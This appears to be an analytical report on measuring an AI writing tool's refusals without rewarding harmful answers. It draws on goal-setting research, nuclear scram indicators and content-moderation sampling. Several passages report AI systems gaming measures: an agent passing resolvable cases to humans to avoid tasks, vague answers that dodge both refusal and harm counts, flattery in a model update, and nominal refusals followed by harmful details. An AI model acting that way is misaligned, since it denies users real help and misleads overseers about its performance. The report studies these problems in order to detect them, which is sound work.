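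Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. The studies they cite found gaming in a minority of the organisations examined (7% to 33%). But Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers may start gaming when they see how much they lose by being honest. The same could happen to a team that kept its safeguard strict while other teams were praised for low error rates.

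Waiting times are in one respect a better target than refusals. A hospital can meet its target honestly by treating people faster, which few patients would object to. A refusal, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, can be the correct response, so a team can't always meet a target for refusals just by correcting mistakes.

Targets can also become harder over time. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so sensible factory managers avoided exceeding the plan by much. If a company tightened its refusal target after every improvement, its team could meet the first few targets by fixing over-refusals, but once it had fixed most of them, it would have to cut justified refusals.

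### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A team can undermine its own goal without trying to cheat. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) studied "surrogation", the tendency of managers to treat a measure as if it were the goal it represents. In two experiments, surrogation was more common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several.

Suppose the company wants the writing tool to be helpful and measures this by its refusal rate. An engineer who comes to think of a low refusal rate as helpfulness might raise the classifier's threshold and sincerely believe that users are better off, so someone checking for dishonesty would find nothing wrong.

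Surrogation may not require a reward. *Making your numbers*, an article about Tayler's work by the consulting firm Roland Berger, reports later research in which people focused on a number once they knew someone was collecting it, even though nothing depended on it. This would matter for the many engineering teams that have dashboards but no error budget. The report is secondhand, so it deserves less weight than the experiments on pay.

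### The dispute over goal setting

Researchers disagree about how often goals do harm. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are leading advocates of specific, difficult goals, which in hundreds of experiments have improved performance more than telling people to do their best. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepts that finding but argues that managers overuse goals and that researchers have largely ignored the side effects.

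In one experiment, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given a specific goal for one kind. In another experiment, people with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal.

Ordóñez and colleagues also describe several corporate disasters, including the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and go on sale in 1970. To save time, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out. The Pinto could catch fire in a collision because of where its fuel tank was. Ford met its goals, but Pinto fires were involved in 53 deaths.

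Locke and Latham (2009) replied angrily in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes their advice that the critics stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They mainly objected that the case against goals relied on anecdotes. They accepted the experiment on misreporting but asked whether it was typical. Ordóñez and colleagues agreed in a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), that the experiment wasn't typical, but argued that most goal-setting experiments give people no opportunity to cheat.

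Locke and Latham are right that a case like the Pinto can't show how often goals cause disasters, because it leaves out the companies that met similar goals safely. But repeating an experiment that measures only performance on the goal won't reveal harm to anything else. Ordóñez and colleagues therefore have the better argument about what the existing experiments can show, even if serious harm turns out to be rare.

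Locke and Latham, quoted by Ordóñez and colleagues, say that harder goals improve performance as long as people are committed to the goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. These conditions also limit how far the research applies to refusals, because a team that has to reduce refusals and prevent harmful answers may well have conflicting goals. In an experiment on choosing stocks, people with difficult goals for both quantity and quality met the quantity goals at the expense of quality.

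### What makes distortion more likely

High stakes seem to increase both real effort and gaming. The eight-minute ambulance target was introduced in 1996, yet some services met it for only about 40% of the most urgent calls in 1999–2000. After it became a key target for star ratings, even the worst service reported meeting it for nearly 70%. Some of that gain came from altered records. A release freeze is a much milder threat than losing one's job, but it gives an AI team more reason to act than a chart that nobody discusses.

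Teams may be more tempted to cheat when they narrowly miss a target than when they miss it by a lot. If the experiment on misreporting is a guide, a team with 1,100 bad events and a budget of 1,000 would be more likely to cheat than one with 5,995. The first team needs to remove only 100 refusals from the count, which it could do by quietly relabelling them or slightly raising a threshold.

Using several measures should help, as Choi and colleagues found, but only if the added ones cover what the first one misses. The English star ratings used about 50 measures and still missed the patients who lost their vision. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to goals that are easier to measure. Refusals are much easier to count than harmful answers, so a team with targets for both might still concentrate on refusals.

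Tying pay to the measure adds to the risk of cheating. Neither Google's sample error budget policy nor Anthropic's announcements about its safeguards link anyone's pay to refusals. Ordóñez and colleagues say weak oversight also makes cheating more likely. That would be a particular risk if the team responsible for meeting the refusal target could also change the threshold or the definition of a refusal without anyone else's approval.

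Involving staff may reduce surrogation. In a later experiment, managers who helped choose the strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures, while merely deliberating about it made no difference. Engineers who helped decide what the refusal count was for might be more likely to remember that some refusals are correct. Ordóñez and colleagues warn that people who set their own goals may choose easy ones. An easy goal could be an advantage for refusals, because the writing tool could meet a 99% objective without loosening its safeguard.

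## What happened when nuclear regulators counted emergency shutdowns?

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction. A protection system triggers it automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, or an operator can do it by hand. Like a refusal, a scram stops the output, is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes prevents a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted scrams since the 1980s, and the industry has warned the agency more than once that counting them could make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down. This is probably the closest precedent for counting refusals as errors, though nobody seems to have established whether the warning was right.

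### How the indicator works

NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the current formula, which includes both manual and automatic scrams:

value = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) / hours critical in those quarters

The indicator measures scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. A reactor with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 2.6, and a fourth scram would raise its score to 3.5. The indicator is green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A white indicator can bring extra inspections.

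A year has only 8,760 hours, so four scrams in a year always give a score of about 3.2 or more. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a fourth scram turned the indicator white for Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey in 2016. The NRC chose the green limit so that about 95% of plants would stay within it.

If an operator fails to make a necessary emergency shutdown, the score doesn't change, just as a refusal count doesn't change when an AI gives a harmful answer.

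### The first warnings

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created to assess itself, raised the problem in a letter to the NRC on July 10, 1985. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that the industry "cannot afford to have any operator feel concern over initiating a scram" that the operator thinks is warranted. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) reproduces this letter and several later ones.

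INPO itself tracked automatic scrams and encouraged power companies to set goals for reducing them, but it didn't publish figures for manual ones. Pate's objection was to a regulator putting pressure on plant staff.

Pate made the case at greatest length on September 8, 1989. INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC plant assessments and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often with the message that the plant should have fewer. Pate added that in several events since early 1988, operators had been slow to scram a reactor when conditions called for it. But Pate conceded that these delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure". INPO also had an interest in the outcome, because it wanted the NRC to adopt the industry's own indicators.

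The NRC (1989) replied on October 27 that it knew of no case in which its indicators had led a plant to act unsafely. But it had already left manual scrams (emergency shutdowns triggered by operators) out of its indicator programme to avoid creating "a hesitancy to scram".

Leaving out manual scrams had drawbacks too. A plant could improve its score by having operators shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic system did, and the NRC had seen one possible instance of this. Manual scrams can also reveal serious faults. In February 1983, operators at Salem Unit 1 scrammed the reactor by hand because the water level in a steam generator was low. Investigators found that the automatic scram had failed, as it had three days earlier without anyone realising.

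Unnecessary scrams also cause problems, as over-refusals do. The NRC had identified 43 events since January 1984 in which a false signal from the protection system shut down a reactor and then a human error or equipment failure complicated the recovery.

The NRC was more worried about state programmes that rewarded or penalised power companies according to how much their plants ran. *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), a policy statement that NRC staff submitted for approval, warned against sharp thresholds and short measurement periods, because a company about to narrowly miss a target might keep a reactor running when it should shut it down. The statement suggested a range of acceptable performance with no reward or penalty, and averaging results over, for example, three or four years. It judged that the programmes' actual influence on safety was small. A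 strict error budget policy also has a sharp threshold and a short measurement period, because a few bad events in four weeks can move a team from normal work to a release freeze.

### The dispute returns

On March 13, 2000, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the scram indicator in its new oversight process. The NRC included them when it introduced the process that April.

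The NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000) records the commissioners' votes. The chairman, Richard Meserve, was reluctant to change the indicator so late. He noted that power companies had discussed the question while the NRC was developing the indicator and had not been concerned, and that they still seemed to disagree about whether it mattered in practice. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the indicator but asked for further review.

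Excluding manual scrams would have removed a lot of information. Of the 178 scrams in 1998 and 1999, 67 (38%) were manual, according to data in Spector (2000), in *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*.

The industry was still complaining 15 years after the first warning. A letter from the commission's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2000) acknowledges a joint complaint on May 19 from the heads of NEI and INPO and from Pate, who headed the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

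### The pilot

The industry proposed that plants count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of "unplanned scrams", because the wording was more neutral. An early draft covered shutdowns within 30 minutes of someone identifying a problem. The trial version covered shutdowns completed within 15 minutes of the first step to stop the reaction, whether staff used control rods, boron or another method.

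The new definition no longer singled out manual scrams but generally still counted them, so an operator who worried about adding to the old score would have had much the same reason to worry about the new one.

Twenty-one reactors took part in a six-month pilot that began in October 2000. The NRC set five criteria in advance in *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal Heat Removal* (2000) and published the findings in *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002).

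| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| Whether the old and new measures recorded different events | Both recorded the same eight scrams |
| Whether a related measure, for shutdowns with a loss of normal cooling, gave comparable and realistic results | The new version recorded two events, close to the 2.42 expected, while the old one recorded none |
| Whether plants could report accurately with little clarification | Probably not |
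| Whether the new measure reduced unintended consequences without adding others | No |
| Whether the reporting burden stayed about the same | Yes, although one necessary clarification could add work |

The eight matching scrams made the two measures look interchangeable, so NRC staff also reviewed the 92 scrams that plants reported in 2000. They found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the NRC and the industry couldn't find a simple and effective one for the other seven.

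The NRC kept the old indicator but adopted a clearer definition of a loss of normal cooling, because the old definition had missed two events it should have captured. The original complaint was that an operator might avoid a necessary manual scram to protect the plant's score, and the NRC concluded that the replacement indicator did "not resolve this concern".

The pilot didn't test whether any operator hesitated, and its design could hardly have shown it. The NRC continued to assess the 21 reactors under the old indicator and applied no thresholds to the new one, so any pressure from the old score remained throughout. The matching totals show that the two definitions captured the same events, but they don't show how operators would behave if the NRC used only the new one.

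A real test would need to compare how quickly operators acted under different counting rules when a plant's procedures called for a manual scram. With only eight scrams in six months, this would probably have taken years. The NRC based its answer about unintended consequences on a judgement about the definition, which was reasonable because renaming a count doesn't remove the incentive to keep it low.

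### What happened to scrams afterwards

NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*, based on four quarters of data, reports mixed feedback on whether the indicators minimised unintended consequences. Plants also disputed individual cases. In *Archived FAQs* (2007), the power company PSEG argues that one scram (a rapid shutdown) shouldn't count because the chain reaction had stopped sustaining itself before the operators acted. A revised guideline from NEI (2009) clarified that a manual scram at 35% power or less doesn't count if it is part of a normal operating procedure. This removed the penalty for some routine shutdowns but not for emergency ones.

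Unplanned reactor trips, or scrams, fell from 285 in 1988 to 92 in 2000 and 44 in 2018, according to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). Most of the drop came before the NRC added manual scrams to its indicator, so the addition can't explain it. NEI attributes part of the drop to better management of equipment, especially parts whose failure alone could shut down a plant. That is plausible, because 120 of the 178 scrams in 1998 and 1999 began with problems in equipment such as turbines, condensers and feedwater systems.

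Still, a falling total doesn't rule out hesitation by operators. NEI also estimated that the risk of core damage had fallen by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8 at six typical plant designs. But the calculation updated only how often problems start and how reliable the equipment is, so it wouldn't have detected operators who had become slower to act.

The share of scrams that operators start by hand would be a better clue. If counting manual scrams had made operators hesitate, that share might have dropped from 38% after 2000. This would be only a rough test, because better equipment could also change the share.

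The industry's latest proposal would abolish a different indicator, which counts scrams with complications, such as trouble supplying emergency power or feedwater. The NRC introduced it in 2007 to replace its measure of scrams with a loss of normal cooling. More than one scram with complications in four quarters turns the indicator white. Riti (2026), who makes the proposal in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, argues that the indicator duplicates other oversight, that the NRC couldn't tie its threshold to a calculated risk, and that its definition causes too much confusion. Four of the eight formal questions that plants had submitted about NRC indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

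Riti mentions operators' decisions only as a past concern about the earlier cooling measure. The proposal even cites the main indicator's count of all unplanned scrams, "manual and automatic", as a reason the NRC wouldn't lose sight of anything. This suggests that counting manual scrams is no longer the industry's main complaint, but it isn't evidence about what operators do. Riti also notes that inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, with or without complications.

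### How far the comparison goes

That follow-up is one of the biggest differences between scrams and refusals. The US industry had 92 scrams in 2000, while the invented writing tool has 5,495 refusals in four weeks. Inspectors can find out why each scram happened and whether the operators acted properly, but nobody reads most refusals, so a company usually can't say which ones were justified.

A plant can also reduce its necessary scrams by fixing their causes. If a faulty pump keeps forcing operators to shut down the reactor, the plant can repair the pump, so nobody has to choose between safety and a good score. The NRC uses the scram count mainly as a sign of such underlying problems. An AI company can ban abusive users, but it can't fix whatever makes people send harmful requests.

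Hesitating also may not keep a scram off the operator's count, because if conditions get worse, the automatic system should scram the reactor anyway, and that counts too. The operator avoids a counted scram only if the problem goes away or the automatic system fails, as it did at Salem in 1983. A safety classifier may have a similar backup in the model's own training, but if both let a harmful request through, the dashboard records a success.

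Operators have training and procedures for deciding when to act, and they decide about one reactor at a time. An engineer who raises a classifier's threshold changes thousands of future decisions at once, without seeing any of the requests. These differences suggest that a refusal target would be riskier than the scram indicator. But most wrongly answered requests do far less harm than a reactor accident could, so a company can reasonably accept some mistakes that a nuclear plant can't.

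The same 1989 correspondence describes the backlog of maintenance jobs, which is a closer match for refusals because the jobs are numerous and individually minor. INPO reported that NRC pressure to shorten the backlog had made staff at one plant reluctant to submit repair requests. An exceptionally large share of the defects INPO's inspectors found there were missing from the plant's records.

The NRC called the plant's reaction inappropriate, but its own staff had independently found that plants were manipulating such measures, especially where they had goals and were compared with other plants. The NRC considered the backlog unsuitable for monitoring maintenance across the industry. Both the regulator and the industry had seen measurement change behaviour in maintenance, though they never agreed about whether counting scrams had done the same.

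## How can refusals be measured without rewarding harmful answers?

An AI company can keep refusals out of its error rate. It can't follow up every refusal the way the NRC's inspectors follow up every scram, but it can check a sample of its safeguard's decisions, including decisions to let requests through.

### A separate refusal signal

The simplest change is to give refusals their own chart and alert, as Anthropic advises. Anthropic suggests an alert based on the gap between the number of refusals and the number of answers from fallback models.

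The alert fires when too many refused requests end without an answer, which is a good way to find a fallback that is overloaded or switched off. But the unanswered requests include harmful ones that every model correctly declined. A team with a target for reducing their number would therefore be rewarded for getting some model to answer every request. Anthropic limits this problem by choosing the permitted fallbacks with each model's capabilities in mind. A developer who used the same alert for fallbacks to other companies' models would have a reason to pick whichever model refuses least.

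The gap between refusals and fallback answers is also easy to miscalculate. When later messages in a conversation go straight to the fallback model, their answers carry the same marker as other fallback answers, although no model refused those messages. One long conversation could therefore add one refusal and twelve fallback answers to the counts, and the eleven extra answers would hide eleven refusals elsewhere that left people with no answer.

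Counting refusals separately also doesn't show whether a rise or a fall is good. *The Refusal Audit*, a blog post for engineers on tianpan.co, describes safety dashboards on which a rise in refusals looks like progress. This is the opposite of counting refusals as errors, but neither approach shows whether the refusals were right.

It makes more sense to investigate sudden changes in either direction. A jump may be caused by a fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of posts the company wrongly removed. A drop may mean that the safeguard has stopped working, which none of the four counting conventions compared earlier would reveal. The writing tool normally refuses about eight requests an hour. If traffic were steady, an hour with no refusals would happen by chance only about once in five months. But traffic falls at night,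 so the team could also send a known harmful test prompt every few minutes and check that the safeguard declines it.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

An objective for over-refusals gives a team neither credit nor a penalty when its model answers a harmful request. It can also hide a problem that affects only some users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures, even where a fallback model had answered. This barely changed the model's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A team should therefore check over-refusals by subject as well as in total.

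Counting harmful answers as bad events gives the team a reason not to loosen the safeguard. Under this count, the writing tool has 995 over-refusals, 500 harmful answers and 500 technical failures, or 1,995 bad events in a million requests. If the team loosened the safeguard until it refused only 500 requests, all justifiably, the model would answer 4,500 harmful requests. With the 500 technical failures, the total would rise to 5,000.

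| Bad events, in addition to technical failures | Before loosening | After loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 99.40% | 99.90% |
| Over-refusals only | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| Over-refusals and harmful answers | 99.80% | 99.50% |

Only the last indicator gets worse. But it still treats a refused novelist and a stalker who gets an address as equally bad. Suppose instead that each harmful answer counts as w over-refusals:

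cost = over-refusals + w × harmful answers

In the earlier threshold example, the current classifier makes 995 over-refusals and lets through 500 harmful requests at a threshold of 70. At the stricter threshold of 50, it makes 2,000 over-refusals and lets through 200 harmful requests. If both kinds of error count equally, the looser threshold is better, with 1,495 errors against 2,200. The stricter threshold is better only if a harmful answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an over-refusal.

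No single weight suits every harm. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic, and a weight that reflected this would be far too high for an offensive joke. It seems better to leave the most severe harms out of the score and investigate each one, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with emergency reactor shutdowns.

For the rest, separate limits work better than a combined score. Suppose the writing tool's limits are 500 over-refusals and 500 harmful answers per million requests.

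| Safeguard | Over-refusals | Harmful answers | Combined indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 995 (missed) | 500 (met) | 99.80% |
| More accurate | 498 (met) | 500 (met) | 99.85% |
| More lenient | 798 (missed) | 800 (missed) | 99.79% |
| Loosened to 500 refusals | 0 (met) | 4,500 (missed) | 99.50% |

With the more lenient safeguard, the system answers 60% more harmful requests, but the combined indicator falls by only 0.01 points. Separate limits for harmful answers and refusals would make the increase hard to miss.

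Social media companies already publish figures on both wrongful removals and missed violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. It also gives the prevalence of violating content, which shows what the company missed. For adult nudity on Facebook, prevalence was 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

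Precision would be misleading without prevalence. The writing tool's current safeguard has a precision of 82% (4,500 of 5,495 refusals). The more lenient one has 84% (4,200 of 4,998), although it lets through 300 more harmful requests. The choice of denominator also affects how serious the mistakes sound. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that these wrongful removals made up less than one in a thousand of all posts.

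### Estimating the mistakes from a sample

To get these numbers, the team draws one random sample from the refused requests and another from the answered ones, and reviewers label whether each request should be declined under the policy. *The Refusal Audit* suggests that reviewers ignore the model's decision so that it doesn't sway them.

Estimating over-refusals takes fairly little labeling. If the writing tool's team labels 500 of its 5,495 refusals, it should find about 90 mistakes. It could then estimate with 95% confidence that the total number of mistaken refusals is roughly between 800 and 1,200.

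Harmful answers are much harder to estimate because they are so rare. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 answered requests and find none that are harmful. The highest rate p that is still plausible is the one that would produce this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The tool could therefore be answering about 1,000 harmful requests per million. The true figure is 500, and a random sample of 3,000 answers would include no harmful ones more than a fifth of the time. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes the same problem at YouTube, where random samples often contained no videos that broke the rarer rules. Liu says an estimate within 20% of the true value needs about 100 violations. To find that many, the writing tool's developers would have to label about 200,000 answers.

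Sampling risky traffic more heavily finds more harmful answers. In the threshold example, 1,305 of the answered requests scored between 50 and 70, just below the classifier's blocking threshold, and 300 of these were harmful. If the team labeled all 1,305 and used its remaining 1,695 labels on a random sample of the other answers, it would find 300 harmful answers instead of one or two.

If someone then raised the threshold to 80, labelling every answer that scored 50 or more would take about 500 extra labels and find 600 harmful answers, so the loosening would be obvious. In a random sample of 3,000 answers, the expected number of harmful ones would rise only from 1.5 to 2.4.

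To estimate the total without bias, the team has to weight the labels. Each near miss counts once, because the team labelled all of them, while each label from the random sample stands for about 586 answers. The other 200 harmful answers scored below 50, and this audit would probably miss them all. Even if none turned up in 1,695 labels, there could still be as many as about 1,800 such answers. So the method is good at detecting a looser threshold but poor at finding attacks that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

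Liu's rule for estimating the total as precisely as possible spreads the labels more widely:

sampling weight ∝ √(expected share of harmful answers at that risk score)

Near misses in this example are over 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as other answers, but the rule samples them at only about 34 times the rate. Most of the 3,000 labels would go to answers that look safe, because those answers account for most of the uncertainty.

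Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses weighted sampling every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the weighting raised the share of violating items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. The risk score affects only which items they check, and a separate language model labels whether each one breaks the rules. This separation matters for AI services too, because a safeguard used to grade its own decisions would repeat its mistakes.

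### Small labelling errors, large effects

When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of what it flags is innocent, as Dobi and colleagues point out. They describe a standard correction:

true rate = (m − e) / (c − e)

Here m is the measured rate, e is the share of harmless items that the grader wrongly flags, and c is the share of harmful items that it correctly flags. If the grader flags 0.145% of the writing tool's answers, with e = 0.1% and c = 90%, the corrected rate is 0.05%. If e were 0.12% instead, the corrected rate would be 0.03%, so the team has to measure the grader's mistakes carefully against human labels.

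Reviewers also disagree and change their standards. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to new reviewer training and procedures. A safety team could waste weeks looking for the cause of such a rise, or take credit for a fall that came from more lenient reviewers. Relabelling some old requests under the new standards would show how much of the change was real.

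Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a common way to handle disagreement between reviewers, in which two people may label an item and a third breaks the tie. An AI company could also report the share of requests on which reviewers disagreed. Many of those requests would be borderline under the policy itself, and a majority vote makes them look clearer than they are.

### Judging a new safeguard

A team can test a new classifier in shadow mode, which means running it on real traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this with its newest constitutional classifiers and found that they flagged 0.05% of traffic. The flag rate alone doesn't measure how many flags were correct, but engineers can use it to predict how much the classifier will block after launch. An increase in refusals of about that size is then expected, but if the classifier blocks ten times as much, or nothing, something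 has probably broken.

The team can also run the old and new safeguards on the same requests and label only the requests where the two disagree. Raising the writing tool's threshold from 70 to 80 changes the outcome for 497 requests out of a million. Reviewers who labelled all 497 would find that the change let through 197 harmless requests and 300 harmful ones. The team can therefore measure the effect of a change quite precisely, and much more precisely than the total number of harmful answers. It would still need adversarial testing to learn how attackers would adapt.

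*The Refusal Audit* recommends keeping 200 to 500 prompts that the assistant should never refuse and testing every release on them. A team that used only these prompts would approve a model that answered everything, so the team also needs a matching set of harmful prompts. Anthropic publishes results from both kinds of test. The table compares Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, both tested without the extra classifiers that protect them in normal use.

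| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API, with no system prompt | 0.01% → 0% | 3.06% → 5.33% |
| On Claude.ai, with its system prompt | 0.59% → 0.34% | 0.46% → 0.47% |

On Claude.ai, the new model refused fewer harmless requests with almost no loss of safety. Through the API, the over-refusal rate had almost no room to fall, and bad responses to harmful requests rose by about three quarters. A team that judged the model only by over-refusals would have approved it for both Claude.ai and the API.

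Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict. Many of the API failures came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add related practical details. A monitor that searches for refusal phrases could count these responses as refusals, so auditors should also check apparent refusals for harmful content.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. When both figures are reported together, someone has to decide whether that trade was worthwhile, because the figures alone can't settle it.

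### Guardrail metrics in experiments

A guardrail metric must stay within a set limit during an A/B test, however much the change improves the metric the team is trying to improve. OpenAI had no guardrail for flattery when it tested its GPT-4o update in 2025. For a change meant to reduce over-refusals, the natural guardrail is the rate of harmful answers.

Because harm is rare, a change can easily pass this guardrail by accident. Suppose the writing tool's team tries the more lenient safeguard on half its users and labels 3,000 random answers from each half. The team would expect 1.5 harmful answers in one group and 2.4 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the team stops the change only when harm is significantly higher, almost any loosening will pass. A safer rule is to approve the change only if the highest plausible rate of harm is below the limit. Then a team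 with too little data has to collect more before it can launch.

Dobi and colleagues suggest a way to get that data with less labelling. They use a labelled sample to learn how often items with each risk score break the rules, then estimate the harm in each group from the scores of all its items. This works as long as a given score implies the same chance of a violation in both groups. A loosened model might produce a new kind of harmful answer that gets a low score, so the team should still label some answers from both groups.

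### Who should own the numbers?

The engineers who keep the servers running should be responsible for technical failures, and someone else should be responsible for refusals, because different teams have to fix the two problems. Metabase gives the same reason for recording blocks separately.

One team should be responsible for reducing both over-refusals and harmful answers. If separate teams were responsible, each could improve its own number by making the other's worse. *The Refusal Audit* describes a related problem, in which each product team adjusts its own filter and the same person gets help in one product and a refusal in another. It recommends a shared policy and set of test prompts, with a review of any team's exceptions.

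The owner shouldn't control the labels, because the easiest way to improve both numbers is to redefine harm. If a company dropped a category from its policy, refusals in that category would count as over-refusals that the team could remove, and answers would no longer count as harmful. A separate group should therefore approve changes to the policy, the sample and the grader.

Outside review can help too. Google asked an expert to review the statistics behind YouTube's estimate of how many views go to videos that break its rules. The resulting report, from the consulting firm Analysis Group, says the reviewer didn't evaluate parts of the method, including details of YouTube's classifiers. Such a review can confirm that the sampling is sound without showing that the labels are right.

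Someone also has to act on the results. Pinterest alerts an on-call owner when a weekly figure changes by more than the smallest amount its sample can reliably detect, typically 5% to 6.5% of the average. Before anyone treats the change as real, the language model labels the same items again and human experts check the apparent violations that most affected the estimate.

### Costs, privacy and remaining loopholes

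The time needed for labelling used to be the strongest practical objection. One person would need more than 3,000 hours to label 200,000 items at a minute each. Pinterest says that language models cut its cost per label by about 95% and let it measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly. A small company could start with a few hundred refusals and its near misses, which would take a reviewer a few days.

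Privacy is a harder problem, because Pinterest checks posts, while an AI company would be checking conversations that may contain medical or legal secrets. Anthropic has had a language model grade samples of real cybersecurity traffic and combined the results in a way that protects users' privacy. This reduces the need for staff to read conversations but makes the grader's mistakes harder to find. Some business customers don't allow a provider to keep their data, so an audit may miss their conversations. The provider can use test prompts to check the safeguard for those customers, but can't learn from them what people are asking.

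Teams can also game a pair of metrics. A vague answer is neither a refusal nor harmful, so a model could do well on both measures without helping anyone. AI agents can also avoid tasks by handing them off. Latitude, which sells software for monitoring agents, describes a customer service agent that passed cases to human staff when it could have resolved them itself. A search for refusals would have missed this because the agent never explicitly refused. Auditors could catch both problems by also checking whether harmless requests got useful results. Users can often judge whether a result was useful, although their complaints are a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified.

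### When a plain count is enough

Some products don't need all this work. In a tool that helps a company's own accountants reconcile invoices, for example, almost every refusal is a mistake, so counting refusals as errors gives the team nearly the right incentive. The count is available immediately and requires no labeling. It also reveals failures that a dashboard of server errors would miss.

Metabase recommends setting separate targets for each product, so a company can use a plain count for a small tool and paired limits for its public chatbot. It also warns that error rates vary widely when there are few requests, but a small tool has so few refusals that someone can read every one and see whether any were justified.

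The plain count is safest when the team can't easily loosen the safeguard, for example because it uses a provider's default settings, though the team could still switch to a model that refuses less. The company should also have good reason to think that harmful requests are rare. With the detection and failure rates used earlier, a 99.9% objective allows for every justified refusal only if at most about one request in 1,800 is harmful. To show this by random sampling alone, reviewers would need to label about 5,400 requests and find none harmful, so knowing who can log in may be more practical evidence. If the company later opened the tool to the public, that evidence would no longer apply, and the company would need to measure harmful answers before keeping the same target.
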